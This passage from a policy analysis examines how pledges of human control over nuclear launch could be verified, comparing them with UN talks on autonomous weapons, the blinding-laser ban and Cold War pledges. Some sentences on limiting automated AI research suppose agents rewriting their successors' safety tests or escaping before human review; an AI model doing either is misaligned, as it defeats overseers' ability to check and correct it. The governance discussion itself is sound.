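Launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who knew them could try to block an order or forge one. Even friendly visitors learn little. According to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, British officials at a meeting on nuclear safeguards gave the impression that their internal review covers everything from policy to weapon design, but couldn't confirm this at an unclassified level (NTI, 2025). Su and colleagues call the access needed for verification "practically impossible", even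 between cooperating states.

Software makes such a pledge even harder to check. Under past agreements, as Lin points out, satellites could watch a state build submarines and silos or test missiles. But nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined state could disguise the purpose of that code. According to an article in Lawfare, full autonomy might be "just a setting" on some weapons. For example, if a launch system waits for an officer to confirm an order, changing one line of code could make it go ahead after 60 seconds without an answer. The host state could make that change the day after inspectors approved the system.

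If the software includes machine learning, inspectors might not be able to predict its behavior even after reading all of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with older verification, in which trained experts could check physical measurements against objective standards. Methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

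To certify that people control the response to a warning, an inspector would need to know which sensors produce the warning, how strong a signal counts as an attack, and what officers do when sensors disagree. Sharing these facts would endanger the host country, because an attacker could use them to fake an attack or hide a real one.

Finally, inspectors would need an agreed definition of human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared definition of "human-in-the-loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". Without one, two honest inspectors could examine the same command post and disagree about whether it complied with the pledge.

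### Which of these problems affect warhead counts

Warhead designs are also secret, but the United States and Russia still checked each other's warhead numbers, because an inspector can count objects on a missile without learning how they work. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads.

Confirming that an object is a warhead is harder, and physicists have developed methods that would do this without revealing the design. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes one. Neutrons pass through a known warhead and then through the object under inspection, and a physical filter scrambles both results in the same way. Inspectors learn whether the two match without learning what is inside.

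The host would need to know that the instrument doesn't record secrets, and the inspectors would need to know that the host hasn't tampered with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that the host's own safety check is a prime opportunity for tampering. To avoid this, the neutron paper suggests that the inspectors bring several copies of the instrument. The host would take apart all but two, and the two sides would use the remaining pair. If the inspectors had rigged one copy out of ten, a host who chose eight at random to take apart would have an 80% chance of finding it.

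This works because warheads of one type are nearly identical, so a known one can serve as the standard. But a country has only one nuclear command system, so there is no certified copy to compare it with.

| Obstacle | Counting warheads | Checking human control of launch |
|---|---|---|
| The details are secret | Yes, but a count doesn't require them | Yes, and the check depends on them |
| The host can change things between visits | Slowly, by building or moving heavy objects | Within minutes, by changing software |
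| Nothing shows from outside | Partly: satellites see silos, but not stored warheads | Almost entirely |
| The findings would help an attacker | Somewhat, by revealing locations | A great deal |
| Compliance depends on how people behave | No | Yes, since an officer must be willing to refuse |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that, with preparation, checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control. Checks on chips would probably miss a program that approves launch orders, because it could run on a single ordinary computer.

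### Proving the human step without revealing the system

*AI Verification*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests several tools for checking military systems in general. For example, inspectors could look for AI chips and trace which subsystems they control. This would help with large models, but a small one can run on an ordinary processor. Finding an AI chip also wouldn't show that a person had lost control.

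CSET also suggests cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. The host could give inspectors the hash of its launch software, and they could ask for a new one at each visit. Matching strings would mean that the file hadn't changed, but someone would still have to establish that the original version kept a person in charge. The host could also hash the approved file while running a different one. In addition, every security repair would change the string.

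CSET's third tool would monitor Van Eck radiation, the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off as it runs. A change in the pattern of these signals might reveal that the software had changed. But spies use the same signals to read computers from a distance, so a government would probably be especially unwilling to allow such a monitor in a nuclear command post.

The closest proposal for proving that a human acted comes from work on armed drones. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) argues that secure records can help prove that a person controlled an attack. In the earlier *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann combined such measures with routine inspections and national intelligence, and expected the risk of discovery to deter cheating. Drones attack often enough for investigators to find a pattern of violations, but with nuclear weapons the first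 useful record would arrive after the launch.

A state could record its launch exercises as evidence of human control. The United States tests its missile launch links regularly, including two simulated electronic launches a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. A sealed recording of a crew turning its keys would show that the procedure has a human step in exercises, but the real system might have another mode without that step.

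A physical gap between warning and launch systems would be easier to inspect than software. Kimball wants warning algorithms kept disconnected from launch authority. An inspector could in principle confirm that no cable joined the two systems at a particular site and that the launch order went out only when two people moved mechanical switches, but the host country could still have built a second route elsewhere.

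No state has publicly tried any of these ideas on a nuclear command system. Warhead verification is much further along, with laboratory experiments and joint exercises on seals and custody. Even there, the neutron paper doesn't claim a full zero-knowledge proof, which would reveal only whether a statement is true.

### What states could do without inspectors

#### Published doctrine and law

When a state publishes its policy, other governments can quote the promise and the state's own parliament has something to enforce. Russia, India and the United States all added public statements in 2026, Russia in its national report. India's foreign secretary said in February that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and in May the Trump administration repeated the American promise of a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The broader American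 wording has therefore survived a change of government.

A pledge written into law is harder to change quietly. France's Defence Code sets out how the government controls the nuclear force, including how the chain of people who keep it secure is separated from the chain who would use it. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, Berghofer (2025) considers this proof that a state can explain its safeguards without giving away secrets. Outsiders can learn from the law how France has divided responsibility, but nothing about the software each group relies on.

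Procurement records can also help check a pledge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is evidence that the military is not seeking AI for those decisions, though it would be unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

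#### Descriptions of the human steps

Governments could say more about what people do between a warning and a launch. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says that, at a minimum, decision-makers must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. For each step, a state could name the responsible post, say what information the person in it has besides the machine's, and explain what happens if that person doesn't respond. The last point matters most, because if the system proceeds without a reply, the step doesn't require human approval.

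Other states couldn't confirm such a description directly. But they could compare it with later versions and with what retired officers say, so a false one would run some risk of being exposed.

#### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. In 1958 the US Air Force used "fail-safe" for a rule that bombers already in the air would not continue to their targets without a further order. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives other examples of safeguards, including coded locks on weapons and the rule that no single person can launch one.

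Berghofer found that only the United States is known to have done comprehensive reviews. Congress ordered two, both carried out by people with security clearances from outside the nuclear forces. The first ran from 1990 to 1992 and apparently led the navy to add coded devices to its Trident submarine missiles later that decade. The second finished in 2024. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress hadn't yet heard the results, but NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that it has. NTI and its partners have also held workshops on such reviews with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

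A government can review its own launch controls without a treaty or negotiation, as the European Leadership Network (2026) emphasised in a February statement. The review gives the government an honest list of faults, which a foreign inspector could never get. Other governments learn only that the review took place, unless the state publishes a summary or makes a visible change like the Trident locks.

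The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asked for reviews of a narrower danger, "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". Reviewers could satisfy that request by checking for ways an intruder could get in, without asking whether the state itself had automated too much. The European Leadership Network would have them also test whether people can still interrupt automated processes and whether responsibility is clear. However, they would lack a standard for making these judgments. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to expand AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

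#### Exchanges on failures and testing

States could develop that yardstick together. Su and colleagues suggest that allies first agree on testing standards, including simulated attacks on their own systems, and later share results more widely, though non-proliferation duties limit how much a nuclear-weapon state may share. Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of governmental experts. These exchanges and reports would show whether a state understands the problem and could give negotiators a common vocabulary. But a state could take part in all of them and still break its pledge.

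An article in War on the Rocks proposes a common numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, but it is difficult to show that a system meets such a limit. If a system has run for *n* years without a failure, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a yearly rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million years without a failure. Engineers can instead combine estimates for each component, as they do for civil nuclear reactors. But those estimates are least reliable for new software in a situation that has never occurred.

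#### Notification of incidents

A state whose warning system malfunctioned could tell its rivals before they misread its reaction. The Future of Life Institute wants a channel for quickly reporting AI failures in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the European Leadership Network would also have states give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. European states already announce large military exercises under the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War.

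A notification would also reveal a little about where a state uses AI in the system. States would have a reason to stay silent, since they would be admitting a weakness. The recipient couldn't be sure that the message was honest, because a state preparing an attack might describe its movements as a computer fault. The channel would be more credible if both sides had used it for years for small incidents.

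#### Lower alert levels and more time

A state that needs hours to launch has much less reason to automate. Software that saves three minutes adds 30% to a leader's time if there are ten minutes to decide, but only 0.2% if there is a day.

Lower alert levels are also the easiest of these measures to check. If a state stores warheads away from its missiles, inspectors can see them there, whereas the 1994 agreements between states not to aim missiles at each other left almost nothing to inspect. Seeing the warheads in storage wouldn't prove who controls the launch, and submarines at sea would be hard to include. The main objection is that states might rush to put the warheads back on the missiles in a crisis. Each could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack, and whichever finished first would have an advantage.

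### Would leaders keep the decision anyway?

Verification would matter less if no leader wanted to break the pledge. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because it sees little desire among leaders to break it, though it concedes that history offers at least one exception. AI Frontiers makes the fullest case, arguing that political leaders trust their own judgement and wouldn't give up the most important decision of their lives. It adds that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power, and that in China the authority to launch belongs to one man. It also sees little military need, since AI is most useful for finding moving targets and planners choose most nuclear targets long in advance.

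This argument is persuasive for peacetime and for the final decision to launch, because the pledge lets leaders keep a power they already value, whereas a disarmament treaty requires a state to give up something it wants.

#### Fear of a first strike

A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war can't personally order retaliation. Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack is *a*, an automatic system would deter a share *s* of those attacks, and the yearly chance that it fires by mistake is *m*. If both outcomes are equally bad, the system lowers the total risk when

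*a* × *s* > *m*

If *a* is one in 1,000 and *s* is a half, *m* must be below one in 2,000. By the rule above, confirming that would take 6,000 years without a failure, so the leader would be guessing. A frightened leader who put *a* at one in 100 would accept ten times the risk of a mistake. Leaders can therefore have a self-interested reason to automate, and that reason is strongest when relations are worst.

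According to an article in War on the Rocks, an automatic system can also make a threat more credible, since a computer would retaliate whether or not doing so was rational. This works only if rivals know about the system, so a leader who wanted the added credibility would announce the breach. A leader who wanted the system only as insurance might say nothing, as the Soviet Union did about Perimeter during the Cold War. Perimeter kept a human crew, which suggests that even very fearful leaders hesitate to automate the launch decision completely.

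#### Pressure of time

AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. More leaders may soon face such deadlines. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon sees China making progress towards being able to launch on warning, though in its own document China confirms only improvements in early warning and rapid response. A leader in that position would want both to make the decision and to have the missiles survive long enough to use, and the easiest way to get both is to automate everything except the decision.

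#### Decision support that spreads

Human control over launch could weaken without anyone proposing to automate a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will enter American nuclear forces first through early-warning sensors and decision support. The change may be slow, since Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are taking "a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. But each addition can be sensible by itself, and no leader would feel any loss of power.

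Lin describes how this could end in an automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation on the leader's desk. AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would follow a machine against their own judgement, but in such a chain the machine would have supplied everything that judgement rested on. A realistic training tape caused the 1979 false alarm, and someone had to look outside the sensor data to see the mistake. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the alarm for a real attack, because such a tape imitates every sensor.

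The self-interest argument therefore supports the narrow promise about the final decision much better than the 2022 promise to control the actions that inform it. It also does little to reassure a rival. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and then in missiles. It was ahead in neither, but AI Frontiers counts these mistaken beliefs among the causes of the Cuban Missile Crisis. A government that suspected its rival of automating the launch decision might put its missiles on higher alert, even if the rival's leader had never considered giving up that decision.

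## Comparison with the rules on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, since 2014. The talks deal with much the same problem as the two Rome requests, which is how much a machine may do before a person has to decide. They have produced a set of principles and a long text agreed by consensus, but no treaty. That record may not predict what will happen to the Rome requests.

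### From principles to a negotiating text

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. After three years of informal meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, according to the UN's *Final report* (2017).

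In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, and the parties endorsed them that November. The principles confirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review whether a new weapon is legal. Others cover risks such as hacking and theft by terrorists, and one warns against describing the weapons as if they were human. None of the principles bans anything. They refer to control only as "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so a state could argue that careful design was enough.

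Disagreement among the major powers helps explain such vague wording. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, published by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that both governments objected in one round to treating human control as a critical issue. In 2021 the experts couldn't agree on any recommendations, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9* (Acheson, 2021). Fourteen states submitted a complete draft treaty in 2023, listed as a proposed "Protocol VI" in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The CCW parties instead asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument" and left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to a UN (2025) document.

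The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the characteristics of the target in advance. The draft prohibits using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

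- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning while in use.
- Someone can switch it off in time, or it can disable itself.

This was much more specific than the 2019 principles. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said that the draft elements reflected real agreement among states.

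On 4 September 2026, the day the final session ended, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that diplomats were unsure of reaching any agreement. The experts adopted a text by consensus, but only after American and Russian diplomats had pressed for major cuts behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that they removed a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on the same investigation, adds that requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation were also removed. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

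In den Bosch still called the outcome "a monumental result" a week later, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the text defined the weapons and required human judgement and control. Austria's delegate called its ambition "quite below our expectations" and blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes, but considered it a solid basis for a treaty. Both assessments are reasonable, because states had agreed on more than ever before, but the requirement to review targets was one of the few that would have made a person look at what the machine had chosen.

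### The American standard

The United States has had its own rule since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. For example, a commander might send an armed drone to search a valley for tanks for an hour. Choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target may be an appropriate level of judgment, even if nobody sees the tank before the drone fires.

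The directive mainly sets out an approval procedure. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Some systems are exempt, including certain defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* notes that the 2023 revision doesn't explicitly mention nuclear weapons, although the State Department was proposing a nuclear clause to other countries only weeks later.

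A president can also change the directive alone. According to Xinhua's summary of the Post's investigation, in June 2026 President Trump ordered that it be revised within 90 days, but the new version had not appeared by late September. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble the ones deleted in Geneva, according to the same summary. American diplomats thus opposed international provisions similar to some that their own military still required, much as France and Britain voted against a nuclear resolution close to their own policy.

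Tan wrote in July 2026, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, 14 years after the Pentagon first defined the term.

### The review conference of November 2026

Most governments wanted to go further. The General Assembly's disarmament committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for the latest one on 29 October 2026. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024 and against it in 2025.

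Support for negotiations was also growing inside the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute, where Brakel directs policy, co-sponsored a forum in New York that September at which ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. By the middle of the review conference, the coalition's count had reached 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding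 instrument.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposed timetables. Seven countries had proposed finishing a draft protocol in 2027 after 25 days of negotiation. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, had proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028.

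By Thursday evening, however, other delegations had suggested alternatives to every important word. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. At about two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Jurist also reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

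The experts now have two years to develop an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The task expanded to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and a whole "instrument" in 2026. But the mandate still uses the verb "elaborate", and one government can still prevent the instrument from becoming law. The conference continued the talks without beginning treaty negotiations.

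### A ban for some systems and rules for the rest

Many states that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban the worst autonomous weapons and set conditions on the others. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people, and limit where, when and against what the rest may operate. The chair's 2025 draft had a similar structure but a weaker ban that covered only weapons whose use would already violate the laws of war.

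The same structure would suit both Rome commitments. The table's weapons column follows the 2025 draft, and the other two columns show what negotiators might write.

| | Autonomous weapons | Self-improvement | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Automated research that nobody can monitor and halt, or that can change its own goals or safety tests | A launch that no living person has decided on at the time |
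| Allowed on conditions | Other autonomous weapons | Automated research within fixed limits | AI in warning, advice and communications |
| Possible conditions | Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Limits on compute, sites, duration and number of new models between human reviews | A second source for every warning, and no link from warning software to launch controls |

A limit like the one on the number of attacks would also be useful for self-improvement. A laboratory could let AI agents build, say, two successive models before people had to examine the result. If misbehaviour grew by half with each model, as in the earlier example, it would be only 2.25 times its original rate at the first review.

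The rule against weapons that change their own missions also applies well to automated AI research. An agent doing this research could be allowed to try new training methods but not to rewrite the tests that its successor must pass. Improving those tests is a normal part of research, though, so people would have to approve each change.

The ban would be harder to write for self-improvement than for weapons. Negotiators in Geneva could refer to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. No comparable law covers AI research, so a treaty would have to define what makes automated research unacceptable. For nuclear launch, states could take the ban from the Lima statement by Biden and Xi, and the conditions from the broader 2022 promise by France, Britain and the United States. A two-tier agreement would let China accept the ban while the argument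 over warning systems continued.

### Why states banned blinding lasers

The parties to the CCW have banned a new kind of weapon before. In October 1995 they adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. They adopted it under the same consensus rule, nine years after Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference.

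Protocol IV is itself a two-tier agreement. It bans lasers designed to blind and requires users of other military lasers to take feasible precautions to avoid blinding anyone. The ban doesn't cover blindness caused as a side effect of a lawful use, such as disabling an enemy's optical equipment.

States gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, and they already had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The United States and China had developed weapons that could blind, but no army depended on them. The drafters could also specify clearly what was banned, by referring to the weapon's purpose and defining permanent blindness by the result of an ordinary eye test.

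People could easily imagine being blinded by a laser, and the harm was hard to justify. The ICRC brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but in September 1995 it announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind permanently. The parties adopted the protocol about six weeks later.

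Nobody inspects armies for blinding lasers, but doctors would notice widespread use because many soldiers would have the same unusual eye injuries. A military would also gain little from using them. The protocol banning them is therefore good evidence that states will give up a weapon they hardly need, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a valuable one.

### Four points of comparison

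| | Autonomous weapons | Blinding lasers | Self-improvement | Machine launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the object is defined | By function, still disputed | By purpose and medical effect | No agreed definition | Clear for the final decision, unclear for earlier steps |
| What human control consists of | "Context-appropriate" judgement | Not an issue, since the weapon is banned | Anything from approving each run to being able to halt | Anything from the final decision to every critical action |
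| Who can check | Each state reviews itself | No inspectors, but doctors would see injuries | Inspectors could check compute, but hardly who decided | No outsider |
| What a party gives up | A great deal | Very little | Possibly a lead over every rival | Very little for the final decision, more for warning and advice |

Under the chair's 2025 draft, a weapon is autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages its target without an operator, so it isn't autonomous if a person does any one of the three. A similar definition of automated research would exclude any laboratory where people still approved each training run, however fast the rest of the work had become. This kind of definition would also work badly for nuclear launch, because it would exclude a machine that retaliated against targets chosen years earlier. Such a machine would decide only when to fire, but that is the decision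 that matters. The General Assembly's nuclear resolution avoids this problem by asking that machines not "initiate" decisions on nuclear use.

The standards of human control for autonomous weapons also transfer poorly. If the commander with the drone has exercised enough judgement by setting limits in advance, a leader who told a computer when to retaliate could claim to have done the same. Limits on area and time reduce the harm the drone can do by mistake, but any mistaken nuclear launch would be disastrous. A nuclear rule therefore needs a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgement. For self-improvement, advance limits could be enough if the next review came soon and the agents couldn't escape before then.

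To verify compliance, the 2025 draft relies on each state's own legal reviews and internal investigations, plus a voluntary exchange of practices. Self-review can work where cheating brings little benefit, as with blinding lasers. It is a poor model for AI self-improvement, because a company or state that secretly automated its research might gain months on its rivals. Nuclear command would be even harder to check directly than computing, but such checks are less necessary because a state would lose almost nothing by keeping the narrow promise about the final launch decision.

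Autonomous weapons have become more valuable during the talks. Ships have had automatic defences against missiles for decades, and software that can finish an attack alone is useful when an enemy jams the radio link to a drone. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September 2026 for an "Autonomous Warfare Command", which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command. An automatic nuclear response has a similar attraction, since it would work even after an attack had cut the leader's links to the forces. But most states already rely on submarines and on deputies who can take over command, so they have less need for software that decides whether to launch.

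### Does the record predict failure?

Three features of the autonomous weapons talks would probably recur. Definitions would be at least as difficult to agree on, especially for self-improvement, where even the companies doing the research disagree about what the term means. Every member of a large forum would again have a veto. If each of 128 states had an independent 1% chance of blocking a text, it would have about a 28% chance of passing unblocked, compared with 95% among five states. The same major powers would also take part. Russia blocked a clause on human control at the nuclear review conference in May 2026, and Trump has rejected an international scheme to govern AI.

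Choosing a smaller forum would solve only part of the problem. The arithmetic assumes that the objectors are random, but the United States and Russia, which weakened the weapons text in September, are governments that negotiators of any serious agreement would want to include. An agreement on nuclear launch would need both. A limit on self-improvement could perhaps begin without Russia, because the frontier AI companies are mainly American and Chinese, but it would need the United States.

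States could also negotiate outside the consensus forum, as Løvold recommends for autonomous weapons. After the CCW failed to ban landmines, Canada and other governments negotiated a ban outside it in 1997, and most countries joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, but the treaty still led its members to destroy many stockpiled mines and clear many from the ground. A treaty on self-improvement or nuclear launch would have no comparable effect without the major powers.

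The main argument against a gloomy forecast for nuclear launch is that the promise is narrow and several nuclear-armed states already make it. The narrowness helps, because it makes the promise resemble the ban on blinding lasers. Existing support for the principle is worth less than it seems, since a government may support a principle precisely because it can decide alone what the principle requires. Russia also told the CCW meeting in September that human control was important for autonomous weapons, but insisted that each state should choose its own "forms and methods". All the parties accepted a text on human judgement and control that month, but in November they still couldn't agree to negotiate a treaty. A joint promise about the final decision leaves governments less room to interpret it than a promise about "control" over all of NC3, so the weapons talks are a better guide to the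 prospects of the wider commitment. The United States and China made the narrow promise in 2024, while the weapons talks were still going on.

The case for optimism about limiting self-improvement is that few developers need to be persuaded. Dozens of countries can build an armed drone and add software to it, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Some of those companies' leaders have asked for shared limits, which arms manufacturers rarely do. Two governments could therefore regulate most of the relevant laboratories without waiting for 126 others.

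Few developers can automate AI research today, which is a significant difference from autonomous weapons. That may not last, because more developers will probably be able to automate research as algorithms improve. The companies are also competing for the advantage that a commitment would require them to give up. States banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, whereas the leading AI companies already rely on AI for much of their research. If the two governments want to act while there are still few developers, they have a reason to start soon with a narrow rule, such as compulsory human review after a fixed number of new models, and to leave the full definition of self-improvement for later.

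## Comparison with earlier pledges of nuclear restraint

Since 1963, nuclear-armed states have made several promises that their rivals couldn't fully check. Some have lasted for decades. Moscow dropped one after 11 years and broke another on an enormous scale while publicly supporting it. Both Rome requests would lead at least partly to promises of this kind, so the earlier record is a useful guide to which ones governments might keep.

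### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline, which at first used teleprinters rather than telephones. Neither government promised that its messages would be truthful. Operators exchange test messages every hour, so both sides know within an hour if the link has failed. The two governments used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when American and Soviet warships were close together in the Mediterranean.

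The US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, signed in September 1971, is the closest precedent for a pledge on launch decisions. Each government agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, "as it deems necessary". Each also promised to tell the other immediately about certain dangerous incidents, such as its warning systems detecting an unidentified object, and to announce tests of missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other country.

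Nobody can check whether states keep the promise about safeguards, and the phrase "as it deems necessary" lets each state judge its own safeguards. The promise to announce tests is easier to check, because the other side's radars would detect an unannounced missile. The agreement has no expiry date, and keeping it requires very little of each state.

Notices can also fail for administrative reasons. In January 1995 Norway notified other governments before launching a scientific rocket, but the notice didn't reach the Russian officers on duty. The launch set off the first strategic alert of Russia's launch-on-warning forces and an emergency conference involving the president, according to *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair 1997), testimony to Congress by a specialist in nuclear command. The European Leadership Network wants states to test their hotlines regularly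 and add AI incidents to the procedures for using them.

### The parallel reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* calls these "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which were politically binding but not verifiable. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (2018) points out that leaders can take such steps without asking a legislature.

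*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes American bomber crews at all 11 bases taxiing their aircraft away from the alert parking areas the next day. Satellites could observe this, but neither country could count the warheads that the other then dismantled or put into storage.

The reductions required little sacrifice from either government. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the US Navy already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships and that Bush needed to cut spending. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Bush also worried about who controlled Soviet weapons after the failed coup that August, and was ready to act even if the Soviet Union did nothing in return.

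Governments never turned these reductions into a treaty. American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia didn't finish its share, and the two sides have no agreed records to settle the matter. In February 2026 a senior American official called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The lead alone doesn't prove a breach, since the 1991 promises didn't set the same limit for both sides.

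An earlier gesture by Gorbachev, a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, had failed. Washington was developing new weapons at the time and thought Moscow had just finished a round of tests. It also received Gorbachev's letter only a day before the public announcement, so officials dismissed the halt as propaganda. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps work better when weapons development has levelled off, though they caution that their three cases can't prove a general rule.

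### Missiles without targets

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. In the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), they promised that by 30 May "those missiles will not be targeted". Britain and Russia made a similar agreement that February, as did China and Russia later that year. The United States and China followed in June 1998, but ten days later the Pentagon understood that nobody had yet worked out any details, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

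According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, the American military complied by removing the target data from three of its four types of missile. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a target setting at all times, so the air force aimed it at the open ocean.

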